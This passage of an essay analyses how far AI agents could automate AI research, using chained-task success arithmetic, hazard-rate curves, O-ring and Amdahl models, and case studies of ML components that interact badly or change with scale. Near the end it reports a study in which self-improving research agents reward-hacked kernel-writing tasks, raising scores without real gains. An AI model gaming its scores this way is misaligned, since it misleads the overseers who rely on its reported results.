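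Clark's loop also makes the fixing sound simpler than it can be. When a larger model performs worse than expected, the engineer has to work out why. One of Owen's participants gave the example of a model that scores 75 percent on a test and needs to reach 80. An agent given that task can have its progress scored automatically, but it must decide which of many possible changes to make. The participant expected such tasks to be common and harder to automate than well-defined ones. Clark replies that agents can automate some of these choices too, and points to earlier software that searched automatically for better network designs.

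Even if most gains are small, there may not be many left to find. Hyperdimensional describes a case where automated researchers raise the rate of efficiency improvements tenfold, but calls it unlikely. Human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains, so automation might double the rate or raise it by only 20 percent. Agents could therefore be excellent at this work and still speed up progress only a little.

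Clark's examples of rare exceptions to the loop are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Clark says that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" and that it is unclear how much of AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. One piece of evidence was a project in which a Gemini model attempted about 700 open mathematics problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved considered interesting.

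That evidence is now out of date, because AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But Clark also suggested that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI invention, which may still be true. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, whereas researchers can judge a new training method only by running experiments, some of them very expensive. Success in mathematics is therefore encouraging for AI research ideas that can be expressed as proofs or cheap tests, but less informative about other ideas.

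Clark thought that relatively uncreative systems could improve themselves through engineering, though more slowly than systems with novel insights. He did not expect full automation of AI research in 2026, but thought that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably below the frontier at first. Frontier models are harder because they cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

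The estimate of at least 60 percent by the end of 2028 also depends on current trends continuing. If they do, Clark thinks models may become creative enough to replace researchers as a source of new ideas. Someone who accepts all five premises but doubts this last step could still expect AI to take over most of the engineering, with slower progress and with people still supplying any radically new ideas.

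## The arithmetic of chained tasks and bottlenecks

An agent that rarely fails at short tasks can still fail at most projects made up of them. Suppose a project has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the project fails if any step fails. The project then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With twenty steps and a 95 percent chance of success at each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

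This calculation leaves out checking. Suppose a test after each step catches 90 percent of failures, and the agent then gets one more try. A step can now succeed at once, or fail, get caught and succeed on the retry:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

Twenty such steps all succeed about 86 percent of the time. To do as well without the test, the agent would have to cut its failure rate per step from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent. Halving the failure rate would raise the project's chance of success to only 60 percent. For long chains, a good test can help more than a large improvement in the agent's skill.

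Test quality matters more than the number of retries. With the same test and unlimited retries, the chain still succeeds only 90 percent of the time, because the agent doesn't retry failures the test misses. With one retry and a test that catches only half of failures, it succeeds 59 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but agents tend to fail at the same things repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time. For independent runs, the figure would have been about 60 percent. In the example above, if a retry worked only half the time, the project's chance of success would fall from 86 percent to 57 percent.

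### Checks in practice

Agents often fail to act on evidence of a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote before the end contradicted the error, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the error. The new plan often kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

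Going back to an earlier point wouldn't have helped much either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. These figures probably make checking look worse than it is, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs that succeeded because a check caught an error. Also, a Claude model annotated the runs, and there were no human annotations for comparison.

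When a person does the checking, the company also has to decide how often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a worker who reviews only the last step of a chain and has the AI redo the whole chain until the result is right. If one review takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected review time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

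The twenty-step project then needs about 2.8 reviews on average, compared with 21 if the worker reviews every step and the AI redoes only the steps that fail. But the AI has to carry out about 56 steps instead of 21. Demirer and colleagues treat the AI's work as free, which is reasonable for a company with a flat-rate subscription but much less so if each step is a training run that uses experiment compute.

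When AI attempts take little human time and the final review is reliable, it can make sense to give AI a step it does badly. In one example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 percent of the time, and a person would do that step better. If each step goes to whichever of the two requires less human time for it, the three steps take 35.4 units of human time. Giving AI all three takes only 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four fail, because the person no longer does the time-consuming first step or checks the middle one.

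The order of the steps matters too. Suppose two steps each take a person 8 units of time, and reviewing AI output takes 6. If the steps are far apart, using AI on either one is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. If they are adjacent and one review covers both, a 62 percent success rate on each step is enough. Small improvements in AI might therefore change little for a while and then suddenly make a whole block of work worth automating. Benchmark scores for individual steps don't show when this will happen.

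### How success falls with task length

Real projects don't come with a fixed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need instead. The hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next minute of that time, given success so far. If it is constant, an agent with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

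S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like a half-life in radioactive decay. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 2^(−40/27), or 36 percent, chance of completing a 40-hour task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the agent would complete an 80-hour task about 13 percent of the time.

Ord found that this curve fit METR's early data about as well as METR's own, and took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, each of which the agent must get right. The fit also suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6 percent at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20 percent. People may be better at correcting mistakes, though averaging over people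 of different ability could produce the same pattern.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, which replaces t/h with (t/h)ᵏ. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's curve fit slightly better still. The table applies all three curves to a 27-hour horizon.

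| Curve | 4-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 90% | 36% | 2% | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 80% | 42% | 13% | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's curve, b = 1 | 87% | 40% | 14% | 16 minutes |

The curves give nearly the same predictions for a week's work, but they differ on a month's work and on how short a task must be before an agent is almost certain to succeed. Ord calls the 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) cautions that even 80 percent horizons are not fully independent of the 50 percent estimates, because the same two-parameter curve produces both. As a result, doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

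Zhao shows that even with a k below 1, the data can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard within each group. Then 28 percent of attempts fail in the first hour, 22 percent of the survivors fail in the second, and 16 percent of the remainder fail in the third. The hazard appears to decline only because attempts at the harder tasks tend to end sooner. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

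All of these readings also assume that the early part of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when they began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect.

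These are small models on an artificial task, and frontier agents may do better. But if the pattern extends to research, multiplying an agent's success rates on isolated tasks would overestimate its chance of completing a project, even if the number of steps were right and joining them posed no difficulty.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

So far each step has either succeeded or failed, but people also do research tasks more or less well. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned. Leaving out capital, expected output is

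y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value.

Ten tasks at 0.9 each preserve 35 percent of the value, and ten at 0.99 preserve 90 percent. One task at 0.5 halves the result no matter how good the other nine are. Raising that task to 0.6 adds about 4 percent of the full value if the others are at 0.9, but 9 percent if they are at 0.99. So if AI research works this way, better engineering by agents increases the value lost to any remaining weakness, such as poor choice of projects.

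Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs can't substitute for one good one. This seems right for the design of a frontier training run, but less so for ideas that a small experiment can test. If one in ten of an agent's ideas works, twenty ideas have an 88 percent chance of including at least one that works, and a reliable test can identify it.

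In another version of the model, workers can detect a mistake and discard the item before the next stage. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, where a mistake wastes the most work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. By the same logic, AI companies would give agents the small early experiments first and keep people longest on the large training run.

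In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a researcher does five tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, so the product of the five qualities is 0.33. A machine then takes over three of them at the same quality, and the extra time lets the researcher raise the other two to 0.95. The product rises to 0.46, a gain of about 40 percent that comes entirely from the researcher's better work on those two tasks. If the machine's quality were 0.7, the product would fall slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31, despite that improvement.

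Automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that comparing people and machines task by task is not enough, and that a company may have to automate tasks in bundles. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two jobs with the same average exposure to AI can change in very different ways. In research, the benefit of automating some tasks depends heavily on whether having more time improves the remaining decisions. A researcher with more time might be better able to interpret a confusing result, but still couldn't get results from an experiment that nobody has the compute to run.

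### Amdahl's law

A related limit applies to speed. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the total speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part now goes. If AI makes 80 percent of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 28 hours and the speedup is about 3.6. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the speedup would be only 5.

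The limit applies only while the rest of the work stays slow, and the incentive to speed it up grows. Before AI, halving those 20 hours would have cut the project from 100 hours to 90. With AI, it cuts the project from 28 hours to 18, for a total speedup of 5.6 times. A company that tolerated slow planning meetings, for instance, would have much more reason to shorten them.

Amdahl's law also assumes that a project still needs the same amount of each kind of work after AI speeds some of it up. But when coding gets faster, researchers may write more code and do less of something else, such as running ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and Amdahl's limit holds exactly. With a higher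 σ, researchers can get around a bottleneck by doing more of the work that AI speeds up.

### What eight times more code implies

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used this idea to estimate Anthropic's researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's labor. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI doesn't help with the rest.

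The simplest version is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula in which σ is 1:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable, which gives a factor of about 2.8. The factor would be about 1.9 if β were 0.3, and about 4.3 if it were 0.7.

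The more general version allows any σ. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g directly, but Kwa finds the value that would produce eight times more code at each σ.

| σ | Implied coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
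|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other work. If coding can't easily replace it, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much code, which leaves them a lot of time for other work. If it can, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the output, because they spend most of their time coding. The uplift is this stable partly by coincidence, since it varies least when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

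Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise is evidence against a strict bottleneck outside coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even with instant coding researchers could only double the other work by giving it all their time, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. A σ of 0.3 is mathematically possible but would mean that researchers now spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausibly low. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

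A serious bottleneck could still appear later. If coding became instant and nothing else got faster, the same formula would cap researcher uplift at 4 with σ at 0.5 but impose no cap with σ at 1. The value of σ therefore matters little for Kwa's estimate for 2026 but a great deal for what further automation of coding could achieve.

The argument depends on the extra code being useful, and Kwa gives three reasons to doubt that. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers' completed changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they were allowed to use AI. Researchers may also produce barely useful code that they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Finally, they may misallocate their time, perhaps because coding with AI is fun. Developers in METR's trial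 misjudged AI's effect on their speed, thinking it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Kwa doesn't think verbosity accounts for most of the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times can't come mainly from a switch to wordier AI code. A separate version of the model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, gives an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. Adjusting for verbosity with a central estimate lowers that to about 2. Kwa's overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 for labor alone. AI progress as a whole would speed up less, since it also depends on compute.

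Nate Rush, who commented on an earlier draft, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. A 2.5-fold increase would also weaken the case against a strict bottleneck, since it is not far above the twofold increase that such a bottleneck allows.

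Someone who already believes in a strict bottleneck could therefore reverse Kwa's argument and take the eightfold rise as a sign that most of the new code adds little. Anthropic could help settle this by measuring how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code their research needs.

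## Combining components that each work alone

In machine learning, a change that works when tested alone can do little, or even make the model worse, when combined with other changes. Calculations of success on chained tasks don't account for this, because they assume that a step that has succeeded stays a success.

Suppose change A raises a model's score by 5 percent, change B also raises it by 5 percent, and the two together raise it by only 6 percent. The shortfall is an interaction: the difference between what the combination achieves and what the separate results would predict. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of revisions to the software around language models, measures it as

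I = [S(A+B) − S(0)] − [S(A) − S(0)] − [S(B) − S(0)]

where S is the score with the changes in brackets and S(0) is the score with neither. In the example, I is 6 − 5 − 5, or −4.

So a team gains 5 percent from B if it doesn't have A, but only 1 percent if it does. Removing either change from the finished model loses 1 percent, so ablations account for only 2 of the 6 percent gained by using both. These measurements are all correct, but a benchmark that tests B alone overstates its benefit fivefold for a team that already has A.

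Interactions can also be positive. In one case in *Beneath the Surface*, an agent's reliability on coding tasks fell from 69.9 to 69.1 with one change and to 68.0 with another, but rose to 72.6 with both. An engineer who tested each change separately would have rejected both. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found the opposite when it tested all 32 combinations of five common add-ons for a small language model that answers questions. Over ten repetitions, the model averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five add-ons.

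Such thorough testing is possible only when there are few components and each test takes little compute. Measuring the gain from one change requires two versions of a model, and measuring the interaction between two changes requires four. Results vary by chance from run to run, and if every run is equally noisy, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single gain takes four times as many runs. A team with 20 candidate changes also has 190 pairs to test and over a million possible combinations.

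### Why separate gains don't add up

Two changes often fix the same weakness. If two filters remove the same spam from the training text, whichever one runs second removes little more.

Changes can also make conflicting assumptions about the hardware. One might save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, while another relies on adjustments so small that this rounding erases them. Each works alone in the standard model, but a model with both stops learning. The best learning rate for the old model may also be too high for the new one, so a change can look harmful when the settings only need retuning. Finally, tests of single components may never run some of the full system's code, such as the software that divides a model among chips.

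In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google stated the general problem in its strongest form, the CACE principle: "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so altering one input can shift the weights on the rest. They extended the principle to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

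Even fixing an error in one component can make the combined output worse. Suppose one model's forecasts are always 10 percent too high, and a second model has learned to scale them down. If someone corrects the first model, the final forecasts become too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can produce an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

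Their evidence comes from practical experience, not controlled experiments, and the principle doesn't specify how large the effects are. If changing one part alters everything else only slightly, the system is still nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and teams can mostly work separately. Whether integration is a serious obstacle therefore depends on how large the interactions are.

### Six improvements to one method

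The best-known measurements come from work on DQN, a reinforcement learning method that learns to play Atari video games from screen pixels by estimating how many points each possible action will eventually bring. After researchers had published many separate improvements to DQN, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them and tested the result on 57 games. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 percent and an average human expert gets 100 percent.

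| Addition to DQN | What it does | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% |
| Double Q-learning | Corrects overestimates of future points | 117% |
| Noisy networks | Explores through random noise inside the network | 118% |
| Prioritized replay, with double Q-learning | Returns more often to experiences with more left to teach | 140% |
| Dueling network, with double Q-learning | Values a situation separately from each action | 151% |
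| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of outcomes, not just an average | 164% |
| All of these and multi-step learning (Rainbow) | Also learns from the rewards of several moves at once | 223% |

The combination easily beat every simpler version. But if the gains in the table had added up, the score would have been about 298 percent, even without counting multi-step learning. The comparison is rough, since medians don't add exactly and some of the scores come from other papers, but it suggests that the improvements overlapped a good deal.

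Hessel and colleagues then removed each component in turn. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning caused a large drop, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the reduced agent fell behind. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning hardly changed the median, although each helped in some games and hurt in others.

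Double Q-learning had raised DQN's score from 79 to 117 percent, but it added little to Rainbow. Rainbow's distributional component could represent only total rewards between −10 and +10. The true totals were often higher, so the agent was already underestimating them. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit offset the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct, and that double Q-learning might matter again with a wider range. If so, the benefit of double Q-learning depended on the range chosen for the distributional component.

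Combining the six also took some redesign. Prioritized replay normally chooses experiences by the size of a prediction error, but distributional learning measures error differently, so the researchers changed the selection rule. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of DQN's. They couldn't search every combination of settings, so they adjusted the most sensitive settings by hand.

One training run took about ten days on a single chip. Running all 64 combinations of the six components once on every game would have taken about a hundred chip-years. Smaller tests need less compute but may give different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites later work arguing that small benchmarks can reveal different interactions among Rainbow's components.

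### Moving improvements into another codebase

Adding a published improvement to a different model, with its own code, settings and design choices, is a similar test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase. They kept the settings of their standard 223-million-parameter model fixed where they could.

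Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly minor, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies between layers), or they made the model bigger or slower, or they originally came from the same codebase.

The researchers checked whether they had built the changes incorrectly or given them unsuitable settings. They contacted the inventors of 12 techniques about the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 more configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard model's 2.182.

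Narang and colleagues mostly tested one change at a time, so their results show that gains depend on the surrounding system, but they don't show how often two particular changes clash. Their tables do include one possible clash. Switching to a simpler form of normalization, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, lowered the final error from 1.838 to 1.821. In models that also used Rezero, a scheme for setting a network's starting values, the same switch raised the error from 1.858 to 1.875. Each version had only one full-length run, so the reversal could be chance.

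Newer modifications have done little better. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and only two passed a strict statistical test. The paper also includes a real version of the A and B example. QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares, raised average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. Selective Attention, which helps a model ignore distracting words, raised it by 0.4 points, but the two together raised it by only 0.2 points.

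Three runs of the unmodified model differed by up to 0.4 points, which makes that result weak evidence on its own. The pattern recurred in models with 3 billion parameters, where QK-Norm added 1.4 points, Selective Attention 1.1 and the two together 1.2, again from single runs. Combining QK-Norm with GeGLU, an activation function, added 1.7 points, the most of any version at that size.

### A training run that started over

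Some faults come from the system that trains the model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Before the main run, the team tested its design choices by training models of the same size on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). The main run was to use 11 trillion tokens and 384 chips.

Training slowed sharply within hours of launch. The full dataset had overloaded the shared storage, which began moving files to a slower system while the run still needed them. The team copied the data onto each machine, but the slowdowns continued. These came from the program that fed data to the model, which built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The index had stayed small in the short tests. Engineers replaced the program with the one from their previous model. Speed recovered, but the new program read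 long documents in order, so a single poor file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data and launched again.

The next two days looked normal, but after about a trillion tokens SmolLM3 was scoring worse than the company's older model had at the same point, even though the older model had only 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM3 was too large for one chip, so the software split its layers across two. Both chips had used the same random seed to set their starting weights, so the two halves of the model started out correlated instead of independent. The team fixed the seeds and restarted training from the beginning.

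The tests before launch had contained the same fault. Each test compared two versions of the model that both had the fault, so the comparisons were fair and the results looked sensible. More tests of that kind would probably not have exposed it. The team needed a comparison with a model trained without the split, and the older model happened to be one.

Once Hugging Face's engineers suspected the split, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it and saw a clear gap. They fixed the code within a day of noticing the poor scores. Hugging Face credits the quick fix to its earlier component tests, which had left few other possible causes. The engineers also isolated the growing index easily, because they could reproduce the slowdown on a single machine.

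An agent could probably have done most of these checks as separate tasks, because each had a clear result. Noticing that a smooth run was underperforming and guessing where to look would have been harder to assign in advance.

### Gains that stack

The strongest counterexample is ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built it in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by changing ResNet-50, an older network, step by step to resemble Swin, a newer one based on the Transformer. They averaged the results of three training runs at each step.

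| Change | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Newer training methods | 78.8% |
| Different balance of layers between stages | 79.4% |
| Cutting the image into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Cheaper filters in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Wider middle section in each block | 80.6% |
| Moving the filters earlier in each block | 79.9% |
| Larger filters | 80.6% |
| Smoother activation function | 80.6% |
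| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Different type of normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image, with extra normalization | 82.0% |

The equivalent version of Swin scored 81.3 percent. Researchers had already studied each of the changes separately, but not together. Nearly half the total gain came from the training methods, before any changes to the network's design.

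Running totals always add up, though, so the table doesn't show what each change would have gained in a different order. Some changes clearly depended on earlier ones. The type of normalization that helped near the end gives poor results in the original ResNet. Moving the filters saved computation but reduced accuracy by 0.7 points, and larger filters then recovered the loss. A team that kept only changes with an immediate gain in accuracy would have stopped before moving the filters. Training failed with the separate shrinking layers until the researchers added normalization around them.

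They also knew from Swin that most of these features worked well together, while a company building a new frontier model has no finished example to copy.

### Integration as a task for agents

Skeptics of automated research argue that a frontier model already contains many tricks, and a new one has to work with all of them. One trick might require the network's internal numbers in a certain format, while another gets its speed from a different format. Someone must then drop one of them or redesign both, which takes detailed knowledge of everything from the network to the chips. On this view, agents that find a hundred separate improvements mostly add to the backlog of the few people who can integrate them.

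But adding a new trick to the current system tests it with all the old ones at once, so nobody has to test it with each one separately. Hugging Face recommends testing each change against the current baseline, keeping it if it helps, and making the result the next baseline. Twenty changes then take about 20 tests, instead of the million or so needed to try every combination. If a new change clashes with one of 32 existing ones, engineers can find which one in about five tests by removing half of the remaining candidates at a time.

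This shortcut can miss changes that help only in combination. Repeatedly halving the set of suspected changes also works poorly if several of them cause the problem or if the model can't train without them, and a conflict between changes might appear only in a run too expensive to repeat. Outside these cases, each test has a goal, an environment and a score, which makes integration look like a debugging skill that agents could learn.

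Some agents already build up gains this way. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code, always starting from the best version so far. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The rewritten agent's score on a set of AI research and engineering tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

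This routine keeps whatever raises the score, so it works only if the gains are real. The same project measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. On kernel-writing tasks not used to choose the rewrites, the rate fell from 55 percent to 32 percent over the run, compared with 39 percent for the agent built by staff. The drop is encouraging because a false gain that enters the baseline can distort later comparisons. But at a rate of about one in three, someone would still have to check many results, and the measurement doesn't show whether the real gains would persist in a larger system.

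In *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 machine learning research tasks, a simple agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best of the more elaborate agents. That approach tended to work best when many improvements were possible. Broader searches did better when improvements were rare, as they might be when two changes help only together.

Agents don't always experiment carefully without guidance. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that added worked reasoning examples to a model's training data and, in the same experiment, turned on a feature that packs several examples into each training sequence. Nobody could tell which change caused the result. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that agents strongly preferred to continue training their current best model instead of rebuilding the data and starting again. This saves compute, but it would have been the wrong choice for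 SmolLM3, whose problem had been present since its first step.

Better tools can reduce these problems. *TrainExplorer* uses specialized agents to plan experiments and identify which change caused a result. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives each agent part of the training procedure and shares the measured results, so that work on one part can build on another. With *Athanor* (2026), a system that handles much of the practical work of running experiments, agents completed post-training from start to finish for about $12,000. The clearest remaining limit was the diversity of their ideas, which suggests that joining the pieces was not the main obstacle there. At that price, a team can afford to retrain the whole model to find which change caused a problem, which is rarely possible with a frontier training run.

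## Results that change with model size

Companies test most ideas on small models first, but the results don't always carry over to large ones. A method that outperforms the alternatives in a small model may do worse than them in a large one, its benefit may shrink or grow, and the large model may have faults the small one didn't. A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with the model's size or compute.

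A language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The curve approaches a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose an old and a new method have the same floor, and their losses above it are

old method: 1.00 × C^(−0.10)

new method: 0.95 × C^(−0.09)

where C is compute in multiples of a small experiment. The new method starts 5 percent lower but improves more slowly. The last column of the table gives its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance.

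| Compute | Old method | New method | Difference | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 5.0% better | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.772 | 2.8% better | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.5% better | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 1.8% worse | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.415 | 4.2% worse | 0.66 |

The curves cross at about 170 times the compute of the small experiment. A benchmark based on that experiment would correctly give the new method a good score, but a company that used the method in the largest run would waste a third of its compute.

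A team that tests at two sizes can see the advantage shrink from 5.0 to 2.8 percent and estimate where it will disappear, but the estimate is very sensitive to noise. If the two measurements are each off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the estimate moves to either 26 times the compute or more than a billion billion times, depending on which measurement is too high.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared ten network designs over a wide range of sizes and found that the best design depended on model size. The ordinary Transformer scaled best overall, though others beat it at particular sizes.

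### Muon and the Kimi models

The standard optimizer, AdamW, sizes the adjustment to each of a model's weights separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the adjustment so that learning isn't confined to a few dominant directions. Muon did very well in small language models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that its advantage shrank when the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it on larger models and more text.

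One cause was that the weights and the outputs of each layer kept growing, past the range where the chips' 16-bit number format is precise. The researchers added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount of text for that size. Plain Muon learned faster at first, so a shorter test could have favored it, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

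The other problem was the size of the adjustments. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical Muon adjustment is 1/√max(A, B). That is about 0.031 if the longer side is 1,024 but only 0.008 if it is 16,384, so the largest matrices learned too slowly, while small ones could become unstable. The corrected rule is

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λ × W)

where W is the weight matrix, O is Muon's adjustment, η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape, and the 0.2 matches the usual size of AdamW's adjustments. With both changes, Muon needed only about 52 percent of AdamW's training compute to reach similar performance, a compute multiplier of about 1.9.

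This version worked in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. Su (2025) recounts in *QK Clip* that another problem appeared when Moonshot moved to hundreds of billions. A model's attention mechanism gives each token a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a logit, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. In small models the largest logit rarely grew too large, and in Moonlight it rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters in which the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. At that level the loss often jumps, and training sometimes fails.

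Of the first remedies, stronger weight decay made the model much worse, and lower learning rates for the query and key weights had little effect. QK-Norm, one of the Transformer modifications from the earlier tests, controls logits in other models, but it is incompatible with the memory-saving form of attention that Moonshot was using.

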